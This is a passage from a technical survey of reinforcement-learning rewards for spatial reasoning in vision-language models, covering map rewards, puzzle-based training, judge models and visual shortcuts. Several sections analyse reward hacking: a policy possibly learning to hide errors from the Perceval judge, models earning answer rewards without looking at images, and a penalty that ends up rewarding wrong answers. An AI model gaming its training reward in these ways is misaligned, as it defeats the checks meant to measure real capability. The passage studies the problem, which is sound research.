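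$$d_{ij}=0.6\,(1-\cos\phi_{ij})+0.4\,\frac{|\ell_{ij}-\ell^*_{ij}|}{\sqrt{10^2+10^2}}$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the angle between the two directions, and $\ell_{ij}$ and $\ell^*_{ij}$ are the predicted and true distances. The relation reward is 1 minus the average of $d_{ij}$ over all pairs.

The relation reward fixes some of the weaknesses of the coordinate reward. A map with every object shifted three cells in the same direction gets the full relation reward, as it should, since the layout is right. A map with everything in the centre gets only about 0.25. But a perfect map turned by 90 degrees still gets only 0.40.

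The ablation used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after fine-tuning on questions about simulated rooms:

| Reward in reinforcement learning | VSI-Bench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 43.9 |
| Format and answer | 45.8 |
| Format, answer and relations | 46.3 |
| Format, answer and coordinates | 47.9 |
| All four | 48.7 |

The two map rewards together add 2.9 points, and most of that comes from the coordinates. The relation reward, which is the new part, adds 0.5 points alone and 0.8 on top of the coordinates. These gains are small, but larger than the 0.3-point spread across three runs of the full method on another model. This ablation is cleaner than SpaceR's because it removes only the rewards. If all the runs used the same prompt, drawing maps cannot by itself explain the difference.

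Guan and colleagues do not use a gate, so a good map earns its full reward even when the answer is wrong. They do not report a run with a gate, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown.

### A map that grows as the model looks around

*Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (Deng, Zhang and Qi, 2026) identifies two other gaps: earlier models receive all the images at once, and most of them learn only from the final answer. The new model requests one view at a time, adds what each view shows to a map of positions and directions, and stops when it is ready to answer. It also writes its reasoning as short pieces of code. One example states that object 1 is to the left of object 0 from view 4, and a program can check this against the map.

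The reward is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\big(1+w\,(R_{\text{views}}+R_{\text{map}}+R_{\text{code}})\big)$$

where $w$ is a weight. $R_{\text{views}}$ scores whether the model asked for relevant views, $R_{\text{map}}$ compares its map with the true one, and $R_{\text{code}}$ is the share of its coded statements that are true. A wrong answer gets 0 for everything.

The program checks the code against the model's own map rather than the real room. If the map has the lamp on the wrong side of the sofa and the code agrees, the statement counts as true. $R_{\text{code}}$ therefore measures whether the reasoning fits the map, and only $R_{\text{map}}$ checks the map against the room. A model could also earn the full code reward by writing one obvious statement.

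They tested each version of the reward on MindCube:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full | 80.4% |
| Without the gate | about 77% |
| Without the map reward | 72.6% |
| Without the reward for relevant views | 72.5% |
| Without the code reward | 70.2% |
| Right or wrong answer only | about 69% |

Removing the map reward lowers the score by 7.8 points, far more than in SpaceR or SpaceEra++. But removing any one of the three extra rewards lowers it by 8 to 10 points, and removing all three lowers it by only 11, so any two without the third add only 1 to 3 points. This strange pattern makes the 7.8 points hard to attribute to the map reward alone. A run with the map reward as the only extra would have helped isolate its effect.

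Deng and colleagues think that some of the loss comes from responses with no valid answer. Their evidence is that F1, averaged over the answer options, fell from 79 to about 57 when they removed one of the rewards. But common software treats an invalid answer as an extra option with an F1 of 0. With four real options, a single invalid response could lower an average of 72 to 58, so the fall in F1 does not show that invalid answers were frequent.

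The gate adds 3.8 points here, or about 40 more correct answers on the 1,050 questions. This is better evidence for gating than SpatialThinker's ablation, which also changed the reference graphs.

Two other recent methods reward maps. *OmniView-Space* (2026) addresses how to orient the map. For a question about what lies to the right of a chair, the model puts the chair at the origin and draws the map from the chair's point of view. Software reconstructs the scene from the images to produce the reference map, so the method does not need an annotated scan. If the answer is correct, the model earns credit for the positions and sizes of objects and for the positions and directions of the cameras. *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (2026) combines a score for the whole map with a score for the order in which the model goes through the views, measured as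 the share of steps that match a reference sequence.

### Teaching the map without rewarding it

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Video2Layout*, object to the grid itself because it does not record the sizes of objects and, in a cramped room, can put several of them in the same cell. Their model instead writes the corners of each object's outline as continuous coordinates, measured relative to the camera's starting position and the direction it first faced. It then calculates distances and directions from these coordinates.

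The model learns to draw such maps through SFT on 12,000 examples from a simulator, which supplies exact positions. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions about real rooms then rewards only the format and the answer. Huang and colleagues say they don't score the map because most questions depend only on relative positions and a moving camera makes a map reward unstable.

They compared several ways of reasoning, using the average score on five benchmarks:

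| Reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.96 |
| Free text | 43.20 |
| 10 by 10 grid | 45.26 |
| 20 by 20 grid | 46.04 |
| 40 by 40 grid | 45.62 |
| Continuous coordinates | 49.28 |

Continuous coordinates beat the best grid by an average of 3.24 points across five benchmarks, but most of this gain comes from QVS-Bench, where the lead is 10.1 points. The lead averages 1.5 points on the other four. The team built QVS-Bench from the same collection of scans as the reinforcement learning questions, although from different rooms.

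Even without a map reward, adding reinforcement learning after SFT raised the average score from 44.30 to 49.28. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 44.00. Most of the gain over SFT again came from QVS-Bench, where the score rose from 38.48 to 56.56.

### Did better maps go with better answers?

A map reward is meant to make answers more accurate by making the maps more accurate. The ablations of SpaceR, SpaceEra++ and the pigeon-inspired method compare answer accuracy with and without the reward, but none reports whether the maps improved, so evidence about the maps has to come from other experiments.

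The most detailed results come from *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MindCube benchmark. One question shows a white jar from four sides, with a different object behind it each time, and asks what is to the left of the jar in the fourth picture. The model has to work out that an object behind the jar in one picture is beside it in another.

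A map alone is not enough to answer such questions. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell from 37.8% to 32.0% when it was given the true map and asked for a direct answer. When it could reason about the map first, it scored 41.4%, about one point more than with reasoning alone.

They then trained the model in several ways. They counted a map as correct if the relations between all pairs of objects matched those in the true map. In reinforcement learning, the model got 1 point for a valid format, 5 points for the right answer, and nothing for an accurate map.

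| Training | Correct maps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, answer only | – | 52.7% |
| SFT, map then answer | 45.5% | 54.3% |
| SFT, reasoning then answer | – | 55.4% |
| SFT, map, reasoning, answer | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with map and reasoning | 6.7% | 50.9% |

The model that drew the most accurate maps did not give the best answers. Reinforcement learning then added 3.5 points without changing the share of correct maps, so the gain did not come from drawing more correct maps. A model trained with SFT and reinforcement learning to reason without a map reached 59.1%. On 1,050 questions, the gap between that and 61.3% is small enough to be chance.

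Without SFT, the format reward produced maps that were valid but meaningless. One model had to include the cameras as well as the objects, and none of its maps were correct. In a printed example, it placed the jar and all four cameras at (265, 436) on a 10-by-10 grid. The model still answered 52.5% of questions correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tried training maps that list the objects in a fixed spatial order, such as clockwise. For the model that drew a map and then answered without reasoning, correct maps rose from 45.5% to 89.0%, while answer accuracy stayed at 54%. For the model that also reasoned, correct maps rose from 35.3% to 73.8% and answer accuracy from 57.8% to 60.8%. After reinforcement learning, the fixed-order version scored 70.7%, more than nine points above the random-order version. So accurate maps may help a model that reasons about them. But the team warns that a model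 can exploit a predictable order without understanding the scene, and uses the random order for its main results.

Within a single model, better maps go with better answers. Huang and colleagues scored maps by the areas, distances and angles in them. As this score rose from 56% to 64%, accuracy on minimum distances rose from 25.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy on directions rose from 70.8% to 76.5% and then levelled off, and accuracy on counting barely changed. These differences make sense because a half-metre error makes a distance answer wrong but seldom turns left into right, and a count does not depend on positions.

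Deng and colleagues give the figures for the 1,050 MindCube questions:

| Map | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in position | 712 | 91 | 89% |
| Some errors in position | 133 | 114 | 54% |

The maps may not account for all of the 35-point gap, because some scenes are harder than others. A model that cannot tell how four photographs fit together will probably get both the map and the answer wrong. Huang and colleagues found that maps got worse when objects were further from the camera or the camera turned more, and either could make the question harder too.

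## Can other models or self-made puzzles supply the reward?

A map reward needs the true positions of the objects, which usually come from an annotated scan or a simulator. Some teams avoid annotations by making puzzles, in which a program alters or marks an image and generates a question with a known answer. Others use a second model, called a judge, to score the output. Judges can also score the steps of a response when the final answer is known.

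### Puzzles made from images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-SSRL*, train VLMs on 81,053 puzzles of five kinds:

| What the program does | What the model has to answer | Chance of guessing | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the image into pieces and shuffles them | The original order | 1 in 24 for four pieces | 16,028 |
| Cuts the image into four and flips one piece | Which piece, and in which direction | 1 in 8 | 4,005 |
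| Blacks out a large square | Which of four pictures fills the gap | 1 in 4 | 20,200 |
| Marks three regions at different depths | Their order from nearest to farthest | 1 in 6 | 20,620 |
| Marks two points and imagines an object at one of them, facing a given way | Where the other point lies from the object's viewpoint | 1 in 4 | 20,200 |

The first three kinds need only photographs, which come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The last two also need the depth of each pixel, which the team took from DIODE and MegaDepth. DIODE's makers measured depth with a laser scanner, while MegaDepth's makers reconstructed it from many photographs of the same place. No one has to label anything, but ordinary photographs are enough for only half of the training set.

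Some details of the puzzles prevent easy solutions. In a quarter of the reordering puzzles, the program paints one piece white, so the model cannot rely entirely on matching edges. The wrong options for the gap are the right picture rotated by 90 degrees, an enlargement of its centre, or a wider view shrunk to the same size.

The model receives a reward for the right answer and for the required format. Reinforcement learning alone was unstable because the untrained model produced valid responses to the hardest puzzles less than 5% of the time. Training therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on about 3,600 puzzles.

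*Spatial-SSRL* states that all the stored answers are correct. This is safe to assume for the first three kinds of puzzle, where the program made the change itself. The viewpoint puzzles are less certain, because the program measures sideways position in pixels. Suppose one object is 1 metre to the right of the camera and 2 metres ahead, and appears 500 pixels right of the image's centre. A second object, 1.5 metres to the right and 6 metres ahead, would then appear 250 pixels right of centre. For someone standing at the first object and facing away from the camera, the second is half a metre to the right, but the program would put it on the left. It would keep the question, because the 250-pixel gap is well above the 150 pixels it requires for a clear answer.

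### From puzzles to spatial questions

Training on the puzzles raised Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy across seven spatial tests by 4.63 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.89 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest gain on a single test was 8.67 points, on Spatial457, which requires several steps of reasoning about a scene.

The gain was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which rose from 60.2% to 61.4% when it reasoned before answering. On VSI-Bench it scored 42.1% after training, compared with 38.8% before training when it reasoned first and 46.8% when it answered immediately. Training on the puzzles seems to have recovered part of the accuracy that the model lost on that test by reasoning first.

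Liu and colleagues argue that puzzles help because putting shuffled pieces in order requires an understanding of layout, which carries over to the arrangement of objects in real scenes. The argument is weaker for pieces that fit together by colour and line, since a model can match those without understanding depth. The case for depth and viewpoint puzzles is more direct, because they closely resemble the questions in spatial tests. For example, "Which region is nearest?" is a real spatial question, and only the marks on the image are artificial. However, a model could often answer it correctly by assuming that lower regions are nearer.

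The team reports that both the photograph puzzles and the depth puzzles helped in ablations. But half of the training set consists of depth and viewpoint questions, so the average gain alone does not show that jigsaws teach spatial reasoning.

### Judging a plan without the answer

Puzzles restrict training to questions that a program can construct. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025) presents VALOR, a method that trains on open questions about images and uses other models to judge the attempts.

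The model being trained is Qwen3-8B, a language model that cannot process images. It writes a plan and then a Python program that calls vision tools. Grounding DINO finds objects, a second tool estimates depth, and GPT-5-mini answers simple questions about a cropped object, such as what colour it is.

One question gives a sofa's height as 0.50 metres and asks for the dining table's height. The program finds both objects and multiplies each one's height in pixels by its depth, because distant objects look smaller. If the sofa is 100 pixels high at a depth of 2 metres and the table 120 pixels high at 3 metres, the products are 200 and 360, so the table is 0.50 × 360/200 = 0.90 metres high.

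The reward is 0 if the response is in the wrong format. Otherwise it is the sum of the weights of the checks that the response passes:

| Check | Weight | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs without errors | 0.1 | Python |
| The plan is a sensible way to answer the question | 0.3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| The plan deals correctly with properties such as height and colour | 0.2 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
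| The plan covers every spatial relation in the question | 0.2 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| The code follows the plan | 0.2 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |

A plan fails the fourth check if it searches for "sofa" when the question is about the "leftmost sofa". The judge receives only text, and dummy functions replace the vision tools during training, so neither the image nor the final answer affects the reward. This is a process reward with no outcome reward, so a good plan earns 1 even if the detector would miss the sofa.

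Marsili and Gkioxari trained on 800 questions. Gemini wrote half of them from unlabelled photographs, and the other half came from Omni3D-Bench, a test of sizes and distances, with the answers removed. They kept another 100 Omni3D-Bench questions for testing.

### Judging the boxes

Good plans still fail when the detector finds the wrong objects, as when Grounding DINO labels baseball caps as helmets. A second loop therefore improves the detector. It lowers the detector's confidence threshold to produce too many boxes, and GPT-5-mini removes the bad ones in three passes. GPT-5-mini first examines all the boxes on the full image, then each box as a separate crop, and finally the full image again to find duplicates. This produced 30,826 boxes on 7,373 images without human annotation. The detector then learns from the remaining boxes through ordinary supervised training.

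The team checked 100 samples by hand and reported that "precision" rose from 0.45 after the first pass to 0.50 and then 0.75. Their formula divides the correct boxes by the sum of correct, wrong and missed boxes, so it is stricter than precision. With 75 correct boxes, 15 wrong and 10 missed, it gives 0.75, while precision would be 0.83. Some of the remaining errors involve overlapping objects of the same kind, such as people in a crowd, or bicycles too small to recognise in a crop.

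### Judges against labels

The table compares VALOR with two VLMs trained on questions with known answers. GRIT used labelled questions about counting and spatial relations, and ViGoRL used synthetic spatial questions.

| Test | Qwen3-8B with tools, untrained | After judging plans | After judging boxes too | GRIT | ViGoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni3D-Bench | 37.5 | 43.9 | 44.0 | 27.3 | 13.2 |
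| RoboSpatial | 60.5 | 61.8 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 64.9 |
| BLINK | 63.9 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| VSR | 68.2 | 70.3 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| GQA | 57.4 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 75.0 | 52.5 |
| CountBenchQA | 68.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 68.6 | 74.5 |

VALOR beat both rivals on five of the paper's eight tests. This does not show that judges are better than labels, because the rivals have different base models and no vision tools. On Omni3D-Bench, the untrained language model with tools was already ten points ahead of GRIT. A fairer test would train the same model with the same tools on the true answers.

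The comparisons within VALOR are more informative. Judging plans helped most on Omni3D-Bench, whose questions take several steps, and did nothing for counting. Judging boxes showed the opposite pattern. However, the 6.4-point gain on Omni3D-Bench is only about six of the 100 test questions, and each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

Marsili and Gkioxari also tried SFT on the outputs that had earned a reward of at least 0.7. This scored 38.3% on Omni3D-Bench, compared with 44.0% for reinforcement learning. But a plan that fails only the judge's check for sensible logic earns exactly 0.7, so the SFT data may have included such plans.

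Much of VALOR's ability comes from larger models. GPT-5-mini, which serves as both a tool and the judge of boxes, scored higher than VALOR on seven of the eight tests when it answered the questions itself. The exception was Omni3D-Bench, where GPT-5-mini scored 40.9%.

### Marking false claims

When the final answer is known, a judge can help decide which parts of a response deserve credit. *SCOUT* (2026), for example, gives separate rewards to different segments of the reasoning. It trains on 24,000 synthesised examples of structured reasoning and reports that its 3-billion-parameter model improved by 16.85% on general spatial benchmarks and 6.3% on complex spatial tasks.

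*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge called Perceval to find false claims about an image. Given the image, the question and a response, Perceval copies out any phrases in the response that contradict the image. A stronger model, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, produced its training labels by checking responses by Qwen2.5-VL for these errors.

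GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage $A$. Min and colleagues lower it for the tokens in the phrases that Perceval flags:

$$A'_t=A-\alpha\,m_t\,|A|$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments.

| | Right answer, $A=+1$ | Wrong answer, $A=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged tokens | +1 | −1 |
| Flagged tokens | +0.9 | −1.1 |

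The correction is mild. A false claim in a right answer still gets 90% of the reinforcement, and a true claim in a wrong answer still gets the full penalty. In the ladybird example, training would still discourage the two correct counts. In a silent group, $A$ is 0, so Perceval's flags have no effect.

A stronger correction made results worse. On V\*, a test of finding small objects in large photographs, plain GRPO scored 80.1%. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 raised the score to 83.3%, but setting it to 0.3 lowered the score to 78.5%. Min and colleagues think the larger penalty fell too heavily on harmless words, since a flagged phrase also contains articles and prepositions.

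On V\*'s position questions, the part of the benchmark closest to spatial reasoning, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.4% for the 3B model and from 82.9% to 86.8% for the 7B model. (The larger 3B gain quoted in the paper's text is for attribute questions.) The percentages imply 76 questions, so the 3B model answered two more correctly and the 7B model three more. Perceval also scored higher on RealWorldQA, a much larger benchmark, by 2.8 points for the 3B model and 1.0 for the 7B model.

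Min and colleagues argue that the policy did not learn to evade Perceval, because the share of responses with flagged errors fell at first and then levelled off. They would expect the share to keep falling if the policy were evading Perceval. This is weak evidence, because the share could also level off after the policy had learned to hide some kinds of error. It could also fall because responses made fewer claims that Perceval could check. Distinguishing these explanations would require counting the errors without using Perceval.

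### Deciding how much each stage matters

*Policy-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Spatial Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yang and Chen, 2026) adds step scores to the reward before GRPO compares the responses in a group. Its method, CALIPER, divides each response into perception (what is in the image), decomposition (which smaller questions to answer) and inference (how the observations lead to the answer).

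For 1,000 training questions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote reference steps for these stages, and a text-only model edited them. The annotating model received the correct answer along with the image and question. During training, another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each response and estimates what share of the reference steps it covers. Apart from a penalty for long responses, the reward is

$$R=0.60\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.25\,(w_pc_p+w_dc_d+w_ic_i)+0.08\,R_{\text{physics}}$$

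where $c_p$, $c_d$ and $c_i$ are the shares covered in the three stages, and the weights $w$ add up to 1. $R_{\text{physics}}$ scores whether the units and sizes in the answer are plausible.

The weights start at one third each and change during training. The program fits a regression that predicts correctness from the three coverage scores, using the groups that contain both right and wrong answers. A stage gets a high coefficient if responses that cover more of it tend to be right more often than other responses to the same question, after allowing for the other two stages. The program then replaces negative coefficients with 0, adds 0.15 to every coefficient, rescales them to add up to 1, and moves the weights a fifth of the way towards these targets. If the coefficients are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.60, the targets are 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65, and the weights move from 0.33 each to 0.31, 0.29 and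 0.40.

In all three models that Yang and Chen trained, the weight shifted to inference, which ended with 58% to 69% of the total. This may be because the last inference step in the printed examples states the answer, so a response that covers that step is bound to be right more often. Part of the inference score may therefore be a second reward for the final answer.

The references are sometimes wrong. One question asks whether a fire hydrant is to the left or right of someone who stands at a grey car and faces the same way as the car, which points towards the right of the picture. According to the reference, the hydrant is on the person's right because it is towards the right of the picture. This matches the stored answer, but the reasoning is wrong. Someone facing the right of the picture has the camera on their right, so the hydrant is on their right only if it is nearer to the camera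 than the car is. The reference confuses the camera's viewpoint with the person's, which is the error such questions are meant to expose, and CALIPER rewards responses for repeating it.

The steps in another reference must lead to a fireplace height of 2.989 metres from a television and stand that measure 2.7 metres. They include an "estimate" that the fireplace is 0.289 metres higher, which no one could judge from a photograph. The annotation records that the image cannot support this precision, but the invented estimate remains in the steps.

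Three members of the research group rated a sample of 100 questions. They accepted 79% of the ratings for perception, 77% for decomposition and 74% for inference, so inference, which ended up with the most weight, had the least reliable references.

Unlike Perceval, CALIPER can provide a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong. But it has no gate like the one on SpatialThinker's box reward, so GRPO can strongly reinforce a response with a wrong answer if it covers more of the reference steps than the others in its group.

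Yang and Chen tested three training algorithms: GRPO, *DAPO* and GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The table gives CALIPER's gain over a reward for the final answer alone, in percentage points averaged over eight tests:

| Algorithm | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +3.0 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| DAPO | 0.0 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| GSPO | +1.7 | −0.8 | +0.6 |

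Adaptive weights beat fixed ones in all nine cases, by an average of 1.1 points. If a trainer scores the stages, adjusting their weights seems worthwhile. But whether to score them at all depends on the model and the algorithm. With Qwen3-VL-4B, switching from GRPO to DAPO and rewarding only the answer gained 1.9 points without any reference steps, almost two thirds of CALIPER's gain under GRPO. Yang and Chen used 200 questions from each test, so an average has a standard error of about one point.

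### How reliable are the judges?

The strongest evidence against judges comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Wan-R1 to generate videos of paths through mazes. They tried using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge to score whether each video solved the maze, instead of comparing the video's path with the known one.

| Training | Followed the exact path | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 76.4% |
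| Reward from the judge | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Reward from the known path | 61.1% | 75.0% |

The judge made the generator worse. It gave high scores to videos in which the ball moved smoothly and purposefully along a wrong path. In one example in the paper, it gave full marks to a video with visible glitches and wrote that there were none. Liu and colleagues conclude that current VLMs often reward paths that look plausible but are wrong, and that training for spatial reasoning needs objective checks.

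That is a broad conclusion to draw from one small judge. Wan-R1 is also a video generator, not a VLM, and a video gives a judge much more to check than a sentence or a box does.

A stronger judge can be much more reliable, at least on text. Marsili and Gkioxari scored 100 of their model's outputs by hand and compared three judges against those scores. Gemini-2.5-Flash matched the hand scores in 87% of cases, Qwen3-8B in 15% and Llama-3.2-11B in 7%. The last two figures would be strangely low for single yes-or-no decisions. But if a match requires agreement on all four of the scores that a language model provides, random answers would match about 6% of the time, so the smaller judges did little better than chance.

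In most of its disagreements, Gemini gave too little reward. Such errors waste good responses, but a policy cannot exploit them to gain unearned reward. The 87% measures how well Gemini judges written plans, not whether it can tell where things are in a picture.

Marsili and Gkioxari argue that checking judgments about the image itself is easier than producing them. When they asked GPT-5-mini to draw boxes, it often made them too large or put them in the wrong place. But the boxes it approved were good enough to improve the detector, which raised scores on RoboSpatial and CountBenchQA by about 8 points each. Checking whether a box contains a helmet is a much narrower task than checking whether a video solves a maze.

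Perceval has to judge claims about position as well as objects. In one experiment, Min and colleagues tested this without training the policy further. They cut off each response at the first claim Perceval flagged and let the 3B model continue from there, up to 16 times. The model answered 62 of the 76 position questions in V\* correctly, compared with 58 for a majority vote among 16 responses and 55 for a single response.

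## Can a model earn the reward without using the image?

Perceval checks a response's claims about the image, but most training rewards only the final answer. A model can sometimes get that answer from the question's wording or from typical patterns, without using the image. Researchers call this a visual shortcut. For example, always answering "2" to VSI-Bench's counting questions scores 62%.

Such patterns can raise scores substantially. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

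An outcome reward gives full credit for a correct answer even if the model ignored the image. Suppose a room has two chairs and a model answers a counting question eight times. In four responses it counts the chairs and is right twice. In the other four it defaults to "2" without using the image and is right every time. Each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so on balance GRPO discourages counting and encourages guessing. Questions with other answers have the opposite effect, but GRPO still favors guessing overall if it is right more often than counting.

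Researchers look for shortcuts by changing what the model sees:

| Change | When | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or remove the image | Testing | Whether the answers depend on the image |
| Blank or remove the images | Training only | Whether the improvement came from the images |
| Shuffle the frames of a video | Testing | Whether the answers depend on the order of the frames |
| Change one fact in the image | Testing | Whether the answer follows that fact |

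### Training without images

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They ran GRPO in four versions, which differed only in what accompanied each question. The untrained model answered 17.5% of the test questions correctly with the diagrams. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Trained with | Tested with diagrams | Tested without images |
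|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | +23.8 | +3.6 |
| Written captions of the diagrams | +17.1 | +3.7 |
| No images | +13.7 | +4.4 |
| Grey canvases | +12.5 | +3.2 |

Training on grey canvases produced about half the gain of training on diagrams, and 78% of it for the 7-billion-parameter model. Grey canvases still produced about half the gain on questions where the untrained model's answer was already readable, so learning to write answers in a readable form does not explain the result.

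The models trained without diagrams still needed them at test time, so they had not learned to ignore images. Their training nevertheless helped them solve problems when they had a diagram. A higher score on questions with images therefore doesn't show that a model learned anything from images during training.

Ye and colleagues used plots of labelled points to test which visual skills had improved. Scores for reading the value of a marked point rose by about 14 points whether the model had trained on diagrams or grey canvases. Scores for finding a named point and reading its coordinate hardly changed, rising by 1.8 points after training on diagrams and falling by 2.8 after training on grey canvases.

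In two longer runs with real diagrams, accuracy on Geometry3K rose to about 44%, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These runs also trained the vision encoder, filtered the data differently and used a different reward, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

Choosing questions that need their images does not solve the problem. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to select about 8,000 physics questions that could not be answered without the image. It then trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-4B on these questions with the images and another with black rectangles in their place. On test problems presented entirely as images, accuracy rose from 6.4% to 10.8% after training with the images and to 13.0% after training with the black rectangles.

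The model learned mostly from the text of the blacked-out questions. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, Xiang and colleagues also deleted text from the questions. Training still added 26.6 points on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, when a quarter of the text was missing, but the gain was close to zero when all of it was. A single question may be unsolvable without its image, but a model can still learn from thousands of them which formulas, answer options and ranges are common.

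Some of this learning is useful. Xiang and colleagues attribute most of the gain in physics to better problem solving, such as choosing the right law and calculating correctly. That is not reward hacking if the goal is to solve physics problems, but it would be a poor substitute for spatial reasoning, where much of the task is finding the relevant objects.

### Scenes in which the image is necessary

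Ye and colleagues then built training questions whose wording gives almost no clue to the answer. Each image shows 8 or 12 labelled points on a grid, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In one scene that point is K8, at (−1, −1). A second version moves K8 to (6, −1), so the answer to the same question changes from −1 to 6. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer cannot get both right.

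Other pairs change which point is the lowest, or change the image in a way that should not affect the answer. Half of the 2,880 training prompts ask for a coordinate, and half ask for the point's label. Correctness and format count equally toward the reward.

The main test measures what Ye and colleagues call discovery, which means finding a point from a description and then reading its coordinate. It uses 20 points per scene, more than any scene in training. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with real images at test time, are:

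| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| 30 steps on grey canvases | 39.3% |
| 30 steps on real images with captions | 54.5% |
| 30 steps on real images | 74.6% |
| 100 steps on real images | 87.5% |

(The 30-step figures are averages over three or four runs.)

When Ye and colleagues replaced the test images with grey canvases, the accuracy of the models trained on real images fell to zero. This drop slightly overstates the difference the image makes, because without an image these models always answer "0", which is never a correct coordinate in these scenes. A random guess among the 14 possible coordinates would be right about 7% of the time.

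The grey-canvas training run is also a limited comparison. By step 30 the model was earning the correctness reward on only about 3% of its answers, compared with at least 97% for models trained on real images. Once it was reliably using the required format, the answers within nearly every group received the same reward, so it had little to learn from. The run shows that the task cannot be learned without the images, but it doesn't show what a model would learn if it could see them and also had an easier way to earn the reward.

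Ye and colleagues' runs with captions test whether a model can earn the reward without using the image. They kept the images and added to each prompt a caption written by a larger model that had not seen the question. From the captions alone, an untrained model could answer 58% of the questions about 8-point scenes and 44.5% of those about 12-point scenes. With captions in the prompt, the correctness reward rose to between 97% and 99%, as high as without them. But when the model trained with captions had to answer from the image alone, it gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 points for matched runs without captions.

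The caption cut the gain by nearly two thirds, even though the images, questions, reward and number of steps were the same. This is the strongest evidence in the study that an available shortcut changes what a model learns. The problem cannot be detected from the training reward, since both sets of runs earned almost the maximum.

The skill carried over to separate plots on which the model has to give the coordinate of a named point. Its accuracy on pairs of these plots, where both answers must be right, rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. However, training only on constructed scenes lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A mixture with one third constructed scenes avoided this loss, scoring 51.9%, and kept more than 80% of the gain in discovery. Each mixture had only one run.

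All of this concerns points on a grid, and Ye and colleagues name natural images as the next test. Photographs of rooms are harder to control because furniture has typical positions. A trainer would need pairs of photographs that differ in one relevant fact. Uscidda and colleagues made such pairs by flipping photographs, which swaps left and right but doesn't change distances or counts.

### Shuffling the frames of a video

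With video, a model may take another shortcut by recognising the objects but ignoring the order of events. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked this while training Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to answer questions about videos. Xu regularly tested the model on 640 five-option questions about the order or progression of events, taken from NExT-QA, a collection of questions about everyday videos.

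The model answered every question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. Xu treats the share of unchanged answers as a measure of how much the model relies on a shortcut. That share stayed at about 75% to 78% for the first 16 steps, then rose to about 91% within roughly the next dozen. A second run with a different random seed produced nearly the same curve.

Xu also tried a penalty for answers that are correct but do not change when the frames are shuffled:

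$$r=0.9\,a+0.1\,f-\lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for a valid format, $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and unchanged, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table is accuracy minus the share of answers that were correct and unchanged.

| $\lambda$ | Unchanged | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
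| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

The penalty clearly made answers more sensitive to shuffling, but it lowered accuracy by 21 to 27 points. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated the original accuracy, and that the penalty removed that inflation and left "a substantial vision-grounded core".

### What the penalty rewards

The formula suggests a less favourable explanation. For answers in a valid format, the rewards are:

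| Answer | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, changes after shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, does not change | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On questions that do not depend on the order of the frames, the penalty trains the model to answer wrongly, because a wrong answer earns more than one that stays correct when the frames are shuffled. Suppose a video shows a red car throughout and the question asks for its colour. "Red" is correct in any order, so it earns 0 at $\lambda=1$, while "blue" earns 0.1. If two of four sampled answers are "red" and two are "blue", GRPO's rescaling turns this small difference into advantages of −1 for "red" and +1 for "blue".

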